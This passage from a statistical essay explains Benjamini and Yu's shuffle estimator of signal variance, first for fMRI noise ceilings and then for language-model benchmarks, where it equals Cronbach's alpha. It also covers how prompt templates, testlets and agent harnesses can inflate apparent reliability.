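Benjamini and Yu repeated the analysis with two permutations that are not exact symmetries of stationary noise. One is the one-place shift described earlier. The other swaps neighboring measurements, 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on.

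| Permutation | Correlation with accuracy | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.009 |
| Shift by one place | 0.905 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Exchange of neighbors | 0.905 | 0.68 | 0 |

The shift does little damage because only one measurement per session, ten of 1,560 in total, ends up in the wrong session. Exchanging neighbors is further from a symmetry because it changes many distances in time, though never by more than two steps. Each session had an even number of measurements, 156, so every measurement stays in its session. The success of this exchange suggests that the harmful noise in these scans stretched over long periods and not just from one measurement to the next.

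A completely random permutation failed, overestimating about as much as analysis of variance. So an approximate symmetry can be good enough, but it has to preserve the correlations that matter. Researchers can check this for any noise pattern they consider plausible by calculating the noise level before and after the permutation.

Benjamini and Yu advise choosing a permutation in advance because picking among the results causes bias. Suppose three permutations give independent, unbiased estimates of the signal variance, each with a standard error of 0.10. Always reporting the largest would overestimate the variance by about 0.085 on average. Real estimates from one dataset share the same $V$, so they are correlated and the bias is usually smaller. On these scans the three permutations agreed so well that the choice hardly mattered, but it would matter more with noisier data. Choosing the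 permutation whose signal shares best match a model's accuracy would be even worse, because the signal share is supposed to be an independent limit on how accurate that model can be.

### How the estimator compares with later methods

Neuroscientists call the limit on prediction a noise ceiling, and they have several other ways to estimate it. No published study seems to have tested the shuffle estimator against them, so the comparison has to be indirect.

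A common choice is the split-half method. It divides the repeats into two halves, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across images. Since each half has fewer repeats than the full data, researchers then convert the correlation $r$ to $2r/(1+r)$. Suppose the signal variance is 1 and each of ten repeats has independent noise of variance 1. The halves correlate at 0.83, and the correction raises this to 0.91, which is exactly the signal share. (*How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* warns against treating this figure as a limit on the correlation, which is the missing-square-root mistake mentioned earlier.)

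Each session might also add a shared error of variance 0.5 to all its readings, with all ten repeats of an image in the same session. With many sessions, the true signal share then falls to about 0.63, but the split-half figure rises to 0.94 because both halves contain the same session error. Shuffling within sessions would still give about 0.63, as long as each session includes several images.

The split-half method works much better when the halves come from different scanner runs. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues used simulations with six runs to compare it with formulas that calculate the ceiling from an estimate of the noise variance. When the noise was correlated over time, a formula that assumed independent noise set the ceiling too high, and the error grew with the correlation. The split-half method, a formula based on differences between runs, and a formula with the right noise model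 were all correct on average. When the brain's responses also varied from run to run, only the split-half method and the formula based on differences between runs remained correct. The split-half estimates varied the most across simulations, so the differences formula looks like the better choice when images appear in several runs. The shuffle estimator is most useful when they don't, as in the Berkeley scans.

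Maier and colleagues show why splitting the data doesn't by itself protect against shared noise. Averaged over all possible splits, the split-half method gives the same estimate of signal variance as the usual method, which subtracts the variance between repeats. On real fMRI and electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, the two methods gave nearly the same ceilings. Like completely random shuffling, both depend on noise being independent between repeats. Filtering out slow drifts before the analysis can reduce the problem.

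They also describe an error in the opposite direction, in which split-half and subtraction methods set the ceiling too low. These methods treat the variation between repeats as noise, but the response to a photograph may change once it has become familiar, and a model fitted to the particular average might be able to predict some of that change. The error shrinks as repeats are added. The shuffle estimator should have a similar weakness, since its model gives each image a single, fixed response.

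Some newer methods deal with noise shared between voxels on one trial, but not with noise shared between trials. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* (Kay, Prince and colleagues, 2025) estimates how noise is correlated between voxels and subtracts this from the correlations in the averaged data. In the paper's simulations, the basic version of this method performed much like split-half estimation.

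Kay and colleagues used complete shuffling as a control. They shuffled responses to 10,000 images, shown three times each, across all images and trials so that no real signal remained. Their method correctly found almost no signal, while the plain averages still showed structure that came from noise. This is a sensible test for false signal, though it can't measure noise shared by the repeats of an image. Their simulations also support the requirement for a large number of images. With only 50 images, adding repeats improved the estimated signal correlations only up to a point, whereas adding images kept improving them.

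*The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* (Pospisil and Bair, 2021) found no consensus on which noise correction is least biased, and reports that some methods in use substantially overestimate how well models fit. The shuffle estimator has had little influence on this debate. Hebrew University's publication record lists 10 Scopus citations for Benjamini and Yu. Maier and colleagues list the methods that more than 20 brain-imaging papers used, and the shuffle estimator is not among them. Even the Gallant Lab now teaches the simple subtraction, using ten repeats of a longer visual stimulus. Researchers who can spread their repeats over separate runs have less need for the shuffle estimator, so its limited use is not evidence against it. But as a result, the evidence for it on real data still comes almost entirely from one person's scans, analyzed by the statisticians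 who invented it.

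## What does shuffling estimate in a table of models and questions?

Benjamini and Yu suggested that their estimator might be useful outside neuroscience, for example in agricultural experiments, where neighboring plots share noise. No published study seems to have applied it to a language-model benchmark, so we have to work out from the equations how it would apply. Models replace photographs, and scores on $n$ different questions replace repeated measurements. The signal variance then becomes the capability variance, which is the variance of expected scores across models.

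The 13 measurements of a photograph were all attempts to measure the same response, but benchmark questions differ in difficulty, and every model answers the same ones. Question numbers are also usually arbitrary, so a benchmark has no time order that would justify reversing the scores.

### Which scores can trade places?

As with the photographs, reordering one model's scores or swapping two whole rows is trivial. A useful permutation has to move individual scores between models. It should also keep each score in its column, so that a score on a hard question is never replaced by a score on an easy one.

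The within-question shuffle does this by taking each question separately and reassigning its scores among the models at random. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2019) studies the same shuffle in a popular method for deciding how many skills lie behind a table of test scores. The reasoning is also the same, that shuffling each column separately should destroy the signal and leave the noise unchanged.

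Suppose four models answer four questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The between-model variance $V$ is 0.1042. One possible shuffle gives this table:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
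| Row B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Row C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Row D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

Each question has as many correct answers as before, but the rows now mix scores from different models, and the variance of the row averages has fallen to 0.0208. Shuffling can't change Q1 because every model solved it. The other columns have 4, 6 and 4 possible arrangements, which makes 96 equally likely tables. The variance of the row averages has a mean of 0.0521 across these tables, which we can calculate without generating any of them.

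### The estimate is an average covariance

Let $s_{qq}$ be the sample variance of the models' scores on question $q$, and $s_{qq'}$ the sample covariance, across models, between their scores on questions $q$ and $q'$. Since a model's average is the sum of its scores divided by $n$,

$$V=\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_q s_{qq}+\sum_{q\neq q'}s_{qq'}\right]$$

A within-question shuffle can't change $s_{qq}$, because a column contains the same numbers in any order. The covariances do change. Over all possible shuffles, each score on one question is paired equally often with every score on another, so the covariances average exactly zero. The average shuffled variance is therefore

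$$\bar V^*=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_q s_{qq}$$

In the example, the variances of the four questions are 0, 0.250, 0.333 and 0.250. They add up to 0.833, and dividing by 16 gives 0.0521.

We also need the mixing constant $a$, the fraction of the signal variance that survives. A model's capability adds the same amount to all its scores, so each of the $n$ question variances contains the full capability variance. Adding these up and dividing by $n^2$ leaves $1/n$ of it, so $a=1/n$. This is an average over all shuffles. A single shuffle can have a very different value, and if it happens to rearrange every column in the same way, it merely renames the models and $a$ is 1. So we should average $V^*$ and $a$ first and then divide once. The shuffle estimator becomes

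$$\hat\sigma_c^2=\frac{V-\bar V^*}{1-1/n}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{q\neq q'}s_{qq'}$$

This is the mean covariance between different questions. In the example it is $(0.1042-0.0521)/0.75=0.0694$. Q1 has zero covariance with the other questions, and the remaining three pairs have covariances of 0.167, 0.083 and 0.167, so the mean calculated directly over all six pairs is also 0.0694.

If models that do well on one question also tend to do well on others, and only capability connects the questions, the size of this tendency measures how much the models differ in capability.

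### The signal share is Cronbach's alpha

Dividing the estimate by $V$ gives a signal share of 0.667. Psychologists have used the same number for decades under the name Cronbach's alpha. Cronbach (1951), in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*, presented it as a general formula for the reliability of a test. Its usual form is

$$\alpha=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_q s_{qq}}{s_X^2}\right)$$

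where $s_X^2$ is the variance of the total scores. The totals in the example are 4, 3, 2 and 1, with a variance of 1.667, so $\alpha=\frac{4}{3}(1-0.833/1.667)=0.667$. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, also write alpha as $n^2$ times the mean covariance between questions, divided by $s_X^2$. Since $s_X^2=n^2V$, this is exactly the signal share from shuffling. The two agree on every complete table in which the models' averages differ, and not just on average over many tables. When all scores are 0 or 1, alpha is the older Kuder-Richardson formula 20, or KR-20.

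Before alpha, researchers usually estimated reliability with the split-half method. Sijtsma and Pfadt explain that different splits gave different answers and that nobody agreed on the best one. Cronbach showed that alpha is the mean over all possible splits. The example has three. For each one, the reliability estimate is four times the covariance between the two half-totals, divided by the variance of the full total:

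| Split | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Q1, Q2 against Q3, Q4 | 0.6 |
| Q1, Q3 against Q2, Q4 | 0.8 |
| Q1, Q4 against Q2, Q3 | 0.6 |

Their mean is 0.667.

Analysis of variance gives the same estimate. Benjamini and Yu note that when noise is uncorrelated, the signal share can be estimated by $1-1/F$, where $F$ is the standard ratio of variation between groups to residual variation. With question difficulty removed from the residuals, $F=0.417/0.139=3$, which gives 0.667.

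On a complete table, the average over all within-question shuffles can be calculated directly from the question variances. The permutation argument is still useful because it shows the exact conditions the noise must meet for that average to be right, and because we can choose other shuffles when the noise doesn't meet them.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) calculated alpha with language models in place of people. The 25 models answered a personality-style questionnaire, and alpha ranged from 0.930 to 0.974 across its scales. The researchers had chosen the questions using half of the runs, so they recalculated alpha on the other half and got almost the same values. This rules out the possibility that they had picked questions with lucky answers, but not a bias that affects a model the same way on every run.

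### A low alpha does not always mean noisy answers

Cronbach interpreted alpha as an estimate of the correlation between two random samples of questions from the same pool. Ellis (2021), in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, gives the example of an examiner who draws 40 questions each year from a pool of 1,000. Alpha estimates how well one year's exam represents the whole pool. For a benchmark, using alpha means treating the questions as a sample, so the interaction between models and questions is part of the noise.

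This explains why the signal share in the small table is only 0.667, even though the models are in perfect order and none of them fails a question and then solves a harder one. If the models always gave the same answers, a rerun would reproduce the table exactly. The remaining third reflects uncertainty about which questions happened to be on the test. Four other questions might separate A from B more clearly, or not at all.

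Sijtsma and Pfadt give a more extreme example, a "test" that adds up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. All three can be measured quite consistently, but they are almost unrelated, so alpha is near zero. A benchmark that combines unrelated skills could also have a low alpha, even if every model's answers were perfectly repeatable. Adding questions would raise alpha if the skills had anything in common. Ellis therefore treats a high alpha on a varied test as evidence that it has enough questions to cover its subject.

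Ellis points out that if each question is run only once, we could even treat every observed score as a true score with no error, and nothing in the table would rule this out.

Alpha also depends on which questions were drawn, and adding more models does not remove this source of error. Ellis simulated 1,000 five-question tests that measured two unrelated abilities, with 10,000 people taking each test, and alpha ranged from 0.16 to 0.75. This is a bigger problem for a short set of agent tasks than for a benchmark with hundreds of questions.

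### Why scores must stay in their own columns

The completely random permutation from the brain-scan example would let any score move to any cell, which turns question difficulty into noise. One row may receive mostly scores from easy questions and another mostly scores from hard ones, which pushes their averages apart. The real averages don't differ for this reason, because every model answered the same questions.

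We can calculate the damage. As with the brain scans, averaging over all free permutations gives the ordinary analysis-of-variance estimate. It treats all the variation among a model's scores as noise, including the difficulty variance $\sigma_d^2$. The expected estimate is therefore

$$\sigma_c^2-\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}$$

Suppose the capability variance is 0.0025, the difficulty variance is 0.05, and the benchmark has 30 questions. The estimate falls to $0.0025-0.00167$, or about 0.0008, a third of the true value. A true standard deviation between models of 5 percentage points would look like 2.9 points. With 500 questions, the estimate would be 4% too low. In the small table, free shuffling lowers the signal share from 0.667 to 0.5.

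Free shuffling would be correct if each model had received its own random set of questions. Differences in question difficulty would then be noise, because a model could score well by drawing easy questions.

Repeated runs can cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose researchers run the 30 questions ten times and treat the results as 300 separate columns. Two runs of the same question share that question's interaction with each model, so they covary for a reason unrelated to general capability. If the interaction variance is 0.05, this raises the estimate by $\frac{9}{299}\times 0.05$, or 0.0015, from 0.0025 to 0.0040. Researchers can avoid this by first averaging the runs so that each model has one score per question.

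### What the noise has to be like

The within-question shuffle preserves the noise level if residuals on different questions are uncorrelated. The formula for $V$, applied to the residuals alone, consists of variances within questions and covariances between questions. Shuffling doesn't change the variances, because it only reorders the numbers in a column. If no residual on one question is correlated with any residual on another, the covariances are zero on average both before and after the shuffle, so the total is unchanged on average.

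This argument allows different models' residuals on the same question to be related in any way. Two models trained on the same data may make the same mistake on Q3, and a third may tend to make the opposite mistake. These relationships don't affect the noise level, but they make it harder to say how precise the estimate is. Dobriban's theorem needs more assumptions, including that noise is independent between the people taking the test, because it concerns the whole pattern of variation in the table, which is harder to estimate than a single variance.

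Now suppose residuals on different questions do covary. As long as they are unrelated to capability, the expected estimate is

$$\sigma_c^2+\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the average covariance between one model's residuals on two different questions, minus the average covariance between two different models' residuals on two different questions. If a badly written prompt lowers every model's scores by the same amount, the two averages are equal and $\kappa$ is zero. But if the prompt helps some models and hurts others across many questions, $\kappa$ is positive and the estimator counts it as capability.

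It can also be negative. If each model has a fixed number of tokens for the whole test, a model that uses many of them on one question has fewer left for the next. Success on one question then tends to come with failure on another, which makes the estimated capability variance too low.

Questionnaires for language models give an example of a positive $\kappa$. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reports alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 on questionnaires where agreement nearly always counts toward the trait. On questionnaires where agreement counts toward the trait about as often as against it, alpha fell to around zero or below, reaching −0.52 on one behavioral task. The models' answers on the first kind moved together because of a response bias, such as a general tendency to agree, rather than a shared trait.

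Benchmarks with yes-or-no questions can have the same problem. If "yes" is usually correct, a model with a habit of saying yes gains on many questions at once, and the habit raises alpha just as capability would. If instead half the correct answers are "yes", and the habit helps on those questions as much as it hurts on the others, it contributes $-v/(n-1)$ to the mean covariance, where $v$ is the variance it adds to each question. This is close to zero on a long test, so a balanced answer key removes most of this bias, which shuffling can't detect.

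### Is shared noise really noise?

Psychometricians disagree about whether cases like these are failures of alpha. Critics say correlated errors can raise alpha above the test's true reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt reply that reliability, in its classical sense, means how well scores would repeat if the same group took the same test under the same conditions. On this view, anything that repeats belongs to the "true score", whether or not the test was meant to measure it. A test's reliability therefore depends on the group and the procedure, and a noisy testing room is part of the procedure.

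This defense works only for someone who will always use the same prompt and harness. Cronbach (1978) later described alpha as measuring consistency "over items, holding occasion fixed", and he had imagined companion coefficients for other kinds of consistency.

The defense also fails for one-off events. If a server fault cuts off many of model B's answers during one run, B's scores fall on many questions together. This shared drop raises alpha, even though B would recover on the next run. The theorem that alpha can't exceed reliability assumes uncorrelated errors, as Sijtsma and Pfadt themselves stress, and the fault correlates the errors.

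Real benchmarks do not satisfy the independence condition exactly. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by Hugging Face that combines six benchmarks. It tested six explanations for why scores on different questions are related, ranging from one general ability to a general ability plus a separate but correlated ability for each benchmark. Under every explanation, some pairs of questions remained related in ways the proposed abilities could not account for.

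They then assigned questions to benchmarks at random and fitted the explanations again. The more flexible explanations still fitted well, which suggests that the leftover relationships don't only follow the boundaries between benchmarks. Some of these relationships may be negative. Hardy and colleagues found signs that training practices that help models follow precise instructions may hurt them on a benchmark of looser, story-based reasoning.

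This is good evidence against strict independence, but it doesn't show how wrong alpha is. Alpha depends only on the mean covariance, so positive and negative leftover covariances can cancel. Some of them may also reflect real but narrow skills. Researchers who know which questions belong together can group them instead of relying on cancellation. Cronbach advised dividing a test into its distinct subtests before using the formula, and block shuffles follow the same idea by moving whole groups of questions together.

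### A running example

Suppose models' true capabilities have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the capability variance is 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each score has a residual variance of 0.15, the benchmark has 500 questions, and residuals on different questions are independent. The noise level is $0.15/500=0.0003$, and the expected between-model variance is 0.0028. The signal share is

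$$\frac{0.0025}{0.0028}=0.893$$

The noise in a model's average has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The expected variance after a within-question shuffle is $(0.0025+0.15)/500=0.000305$. The shuffle formula then gives $(0.0028-0.000305)/0.998=0.0025$, the correct value.

Actual estimates will vary, mainly because benchmarks compare few models. Psychologists often have hundreds of test takers, but a benchmark table may have only 20 models. Sijtsma and Pfadt cite a result that, for normally distributed scores from $M$ test takers, the estimate of $1-\alpha$ is too large on average by a factor of $(M-1)/(M-3)$. With 20 models, the average estimate of $\alpha$ in the running example would be 0.88 instead of 0.893, and nine out of ten estimates would fall between about 0.80 and 0.93. With five models, the average would be 0.79. These figures assume that the models are independent draws from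 a larger population.

A small amount of shared noise can do much more harm. Suppose any two residuals from the same model have a correlation of 0.01, and residuals from different models are uncorrelated. Then $\kappa=0.01\times0.15=0.0015$. A prompt that shifted each model's score by its own random amount, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, would have the same effect. The estimated capability variance rises from 0.0025 to 0.0040. The true signal share falls to 0.58 because the averages are noisier, but alpha rises to 0.93. Adding questions widens the gap, because alpha approaches 1 while the true share never exceeds 0.625.

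## What happens when questions share a prompt, a topic or a harness?

A benchmark usually wraps every question in the same prompt template, the fixed text that tells the model what to do and how to format its answer. Changing the template can change the scores in two ways. Suppose two models answer the same questions under two templates, with these percentages correct:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Average |
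|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74 | 62 | 68 |
| Model B | 66 | 60 | 63 |
| Average | 70 | 61 | 65.5 |

Template 1 is easier for both models. Its average effect is +4.5 points relative to the overall mean, which cancels when we compare models that used the same template. But template 1 suits A better than B. After we subtract each model's average and the template's average effect, A has 1.5 points left over and B has −1.5. These leftovers are the model-by-condition effect. They don't cancel, so A leads by 8 points under template 1 and by 2 under template 2, although its average lead is 5.

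We can split the effect of any shared condition in the same way, whether it is a harness, a time limit, a reading passage or a set of worked examples in the prompt.

### One template for every question

In the running example, models' capabilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, there are 500 questions, and each score has an independent residual with variance 0.15. Now add a model-by-template effect with a standard deviation of 2 points, or a variance of 0.0004, that is unrelated to capability. If one template serves the whole benchmark, this effect adds the same amount to all 500 of a model's scores, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The expected between-model variance is

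$$E[V] = 0.0025 + 0.0004 + 0.0003 = 0.0032$$

If capability means expected performance over all reasonable templates, the true signal share is $0.0025/0.0032 = 0.781$.

The within-question shuffle gives a different answer. The variance among models on each question is $0.0025+0.0004+0.15=0.1529$, so the expected shuffled variance is $0.1529/500$, or 0.000306. The estimated capability variance is then

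$$\frac{0.0032-0.000306}{1-1/500}=0.0029$$

and the reported share is $0.0029/0.0032=0.906$. The shuffle has counted the whole template effect as capability.

A cleverer permutation wouldn't help. Capability and the template effect both add a constant to a model's entire row, so any rearrangement mixes them equally. If a fraction $a$ of the capability variance survives, the same fraction of the template variance $\sigma_t^2$ survives too:

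$$E[V^*] = a(\sigma_c^2+\sigma_t^2)+N_0$$

Here $N_0$ is the rest of the noise, which we assume the permutation conserves. Subtracting the expression above from $E[V]$ and dividing by $1-a$ always gives $\sigma_c^2+\sigma_t^2$. A table from models with a capability variance of 0.0029 and no template effects would have the same variances and covariances, so we can't use them to tell the two cases apart.

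Even with unlimited questions, the true share could rise only to $0.0025/0.0029=0.862$. Separating the two effects requires scores under other templates. However, 0.906 is correct for someone who will only use this template.

### Several templates and the block shuffle

Suppose we instead split the 500 questions into five blocks of 100 and give each block its own template, using the same assignment for every model. If a model's template effects are independent across blocks, averaging reduces their variance to $0.0004/5=0.00008$. The expected between-model variance falls to 0.00288 and the true signal share rises to 0.868, without any extra model calls.

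The within-question shuffle still overestimates the share, though by less. It estimates the mean covariance between different questions, which is 0.0029 for two questions in the same block and 0.0025 for two in different blocks. Each question shares its block with 99 of the other 499, so the expected estimate is

$$0.0025+\frac{99}{499}\times0.0004=0.00258$$

and the reported share is 0.896.

A block shuffle can correct this. It keeps each model's 100 scores under a template together as a block and reassigns the blocks among the models, separately for each template. Row A might receive model D's scores under template 1 and model B's under template 2. The scores in a block still share their noise after the shuffle, as in the scanner sessions that Benjamini and Yu kept together.

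The calculation is the same as before, with five block averages in place of 500 questions. The variance of a block average among models is $0.0025+0.0004+0.15/100=0.0044$. Averaged over all block shuffles, the variance of the row averages is $0.0044/5=0.00088$. Capability contributes a fifth of its variance to this, so $a=1/5$, and the estimate is

$$\frac{0.00288-0.00088}{1-1/5}=0.0025$$

This is the true capability variance. It is also the mean covariance between different blocks, and dividing it by $V$ gives Cronbach's alpha for a test with five long questions. If the blocks differ in size, $a$ is the sum of their squared shares of the questions.

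The block shuffle gives a less stable estimate than the within-question shuffle because it estimates the noise from only five scores per model and multiplies the difference between $V$ and $V^*$ by 1.25. With 20 models and normally distributed effects, nine out of ten block-shuffle estimates of the signal share would fall between about 0.74 and 0.92. The within-question shuffle's range would be narrower, about 0.80 to 0.93, but centered too high. With two templates of 250 questions each, the true share is 0.833 and the block shuffle's range widens to between 0.64 and 0.92. With a single template, $a=1$ and the formula gives no answer.

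Using many templates from the start is better. With 50 templates, each used for ten questions, the true share is 0.890 and the within-question shuffle gives 0.893, so the simple method is accurate enough. The templates have to be varied, though. If all 50 require an answer without reasoning, a model that needs to reason will lose points in every block, and either shuffle will count those lost points as low capability.

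### Passages, repositories and subjects

Many benchmarks contain natural blocks of questions that share material, which psychometricians call testlets. A reading test may ask ten questions about each passage, and a coding benchmark may take many tasks from one software project's repository. Testlets tend to violate local independence, the assumption that once we know a person's ability, their answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. Common tools for checking benchmarks rely on this assumption. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses three psychometric statistics to look for faulty questions and lists local independence as an assumption of two of them.

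Treating the questions in a testlet as independent makes a test look more reliable than it is. Suppose a benchmark has ten passages with ten questions each, a capability variance of 0.0025, a residual variance of 0.15, and a correlation of only 0.1 between a model's residuals on the same passage. The true signal share is then 0.47, but ordinary alpha, which is the within-question shuffle, gives 0.72. Scoring each passage as one long question, as psychometricians often do, is equivalent to a block shuffle and gives 0.47.

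Miller used scores from Anthropic's models to measure how much real questions cluster. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error of a model's average was 3.05 times as large after allowing for clusters. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, with three or four questions per passage. If every DROP passage had the same number of questions, the ratio of 3.05 would imply a correlation of about 0.5 between scores on questions about the same passage.

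These ratios describe one model's score, so they don't show how much alpha is inflated. Part of the correlation arises because some passages are hard for every model, and this part cancels when two models are compared. Miller therefore gives a separate formula for comparisons, which applies the cluster correction to the differences between the models' scores. A benchmark could have a ratio of 3 for single scores but need hardly any correction for comparisons.

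*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reports a similar figure for SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The project a task came from explained 7% of the variance in task difficulty. This figure too measures shared difficulty, not whether some models are unusually good at particular projects, which is what would affect the comparison.

Suppose the five blocks in the running example are five subjects, and the block effects, with a standard deviation of 2 points, are each model's strengths and weaknesses in those subjects. If we want scores to generalize to new subjects of the same general kind, these effects are noise, and the block shuffle's 0.868 is correct. If we only want them to generalize to new questions in the same five subjects, a model's average strength across those subjects is part of its capability. The capability variance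 is then $0.0025+0.00008=0.00258$, and the signal share is 0.896, which matches the within-question shuffle to three decimals. The right shuffle therefore depends on whether the blocks are a sample of the subjects we want to measure or all of them.

For reading passages, the block shuffle is nearly always the better choice, because people rarely care how well a model understands those particular texts. The subjects in a school exam often make up the whole syllabus, which favors the within-question shuffle. For repositories, the choice depends on who is using the score. A company that wants an agent for its own code needs to know how the agent performs on new repositories, whereas a maintainer of one of the 12 projects may value a model's familiarity with that project.

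Unequal blocks also make the estimate less stable. If one repository supplied half of the tasks and the other 11 split the rest equally, $a$ would be 0.27, and the block shuffle would mix capability less well than with four equal blocks.

### How much do prompts matter?

The answer depends heavily on which prompts researchers try and which variance they divide by. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from popular benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks, personas and emotional phrases, and had a language model paraphrase the questions. A language model checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest word changes and found that only five had lost crucial information.

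They then made a table for each model and benchmark, with questions as rows and versions of the prompt as columns. The variance of the scores in the table has two parts. One is the variance of the questions' average scores, which reflects how much easier some questions consistently are for the model. The other is the average variance within a question, which reflects how often a question's score flips between versions. For example, a question that the model answers correctly in eight of ten versions has a variance of $0.8\times0.2=0.16$.

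The flips made up about half of the variance for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper limits on the effect of prompts, because the researchers ran each version only once and some answers would have flipped on a rerun anyway. Harsher changes would also have produced larger shares.

Even a share of one half may do little harm to a comparison if the flips on different questions are independent. They are then part of the question-level residual, which shrinks with averaging and which the within-question shuffle handles correctly. The flips matter much more when a prompt moves one model's scores on many questions in the same direction.

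We can estimate this for individual changes from the average scores that Romanou and colleagues report. The table below covers their eight main models, tested without worked examples in the prompt and averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column is the standard deviation of the loss across models, which is the part that doesn't cancel. It includes a little rerun noise.

| Change to the question | Average loss (points) | Standard deviation across models (points) |
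|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Paraphrase with different words | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Typos and quotation marks lower the average score about equally. Typos lower most models' scores by similar amounts, but quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points and GPT-5's by only 0.8. Paraphrasing does little harm on average, but it lowered GPT-5's score by 4.8 points and raised Llama 3.1-8B's by 2.7. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to how much a prompt distorts a comparison between models. The running example assumes a template effect of 2 points, which is about the size of the effect of typos or paraphrasing.

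A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This measure is sensitive because two models with nearly equal scores can swap places after a tiny change.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found a much smaller prompt effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Three models answered 200 questions under four prompt templates, with eight reruns at each of three temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are). All the prompt terms together explained 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the templates. Romanou and colleagues, however, attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt.

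Much of the disagreement arises because Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of single answers, while Messing divides up the variance of an average over many questions and several templates. Suppose half of the single-answer variance comes from differences between questions and half from prompt-induced flips that are independent across questions. An average over 200 questions and four templates averages the flips over 800 combinations, but the differences between questions over only 200. The prompt's share then falls from 50% to 20%, although the models' behavior hasn't changed.

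The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from the prompts. Messing treats templates as interchangeable only if they share the same task, question content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. This allows different wordings of an instruction, which is a much narrower range than a mix of typos, personas and strings of quotation marks. Messing also reran each prompt, so rerun noise didn't count as a prompt effect.

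A fifth template, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, shows how much this rule matters. Many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded the template from the main analysis, but scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion makes sense for estimating the effect of ordinary rewording. But a benchmark that used only this template would partly measure how briefly each model answers, and shuffling would count brevity as capability.

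### Harnesses

An agent's score depends on its harness as well as the wording of its prompt. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, determines what tools the model has and how often it can retry. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* finds differences between harnesses of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified.

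These gaps don't show how large the model-by-harness effect is. If the same change of harness raised one model's score by 11 points and another's by 15, the gap between the models would change by only 4 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four harnesses on τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks. Each model's scores in its best and worst harnesses differed by 20 to 27 points, but the same harness was worst for all three, so part of the difference was the harness's average effect across models. Each combination was run on only 15 tasks, and rerunning one combination changed its score by 13 points, so the data can't show much about which harness suits which model.

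Messing estimated that the model-by-harness effect has a standard deviation of 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The estimate used 17 models and six harnesses. In the running example, an effect this large would lower the true signal share to 0.62, but the within-question shuffle would still give 0.93. For the difference between two models, the standard deviation is $3.5\sqrt2$, or 4.9 points. So even with unlimited tasks, one model would have to lead by nearly 10 points in one harness before a 95% interval for the difference in other harnesses excluded zero.

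The published Terminal-Bench intervals include only variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models in the ranking. Messing's intervals, which come from a general framework for evaluation error, are wider and separate none of them. They are wider partly because of the harness effect and partly because they treat the 89 tasks as a sample. In Miller's example of two models whose expected scores have a correlation of 0.5, sampling 89 tasks would by itself give the difference between their scores a standard error of 3.1 points.

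Bulut compared harness effects with the differences between models on the log-odds scale. On SWE-bench Verified, the analysis focused on 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two harnesses and every harness ran at least two models. Models accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, harnesses for 14%, and specific model-harness pairings for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the figures were 88%, 8% and 4%. The SWE-bench Verified estimates are imprecise, and the interval for the harness share runs from 2% to 39%. The pairing share includes some rerun noise, since most pairings ran only once.

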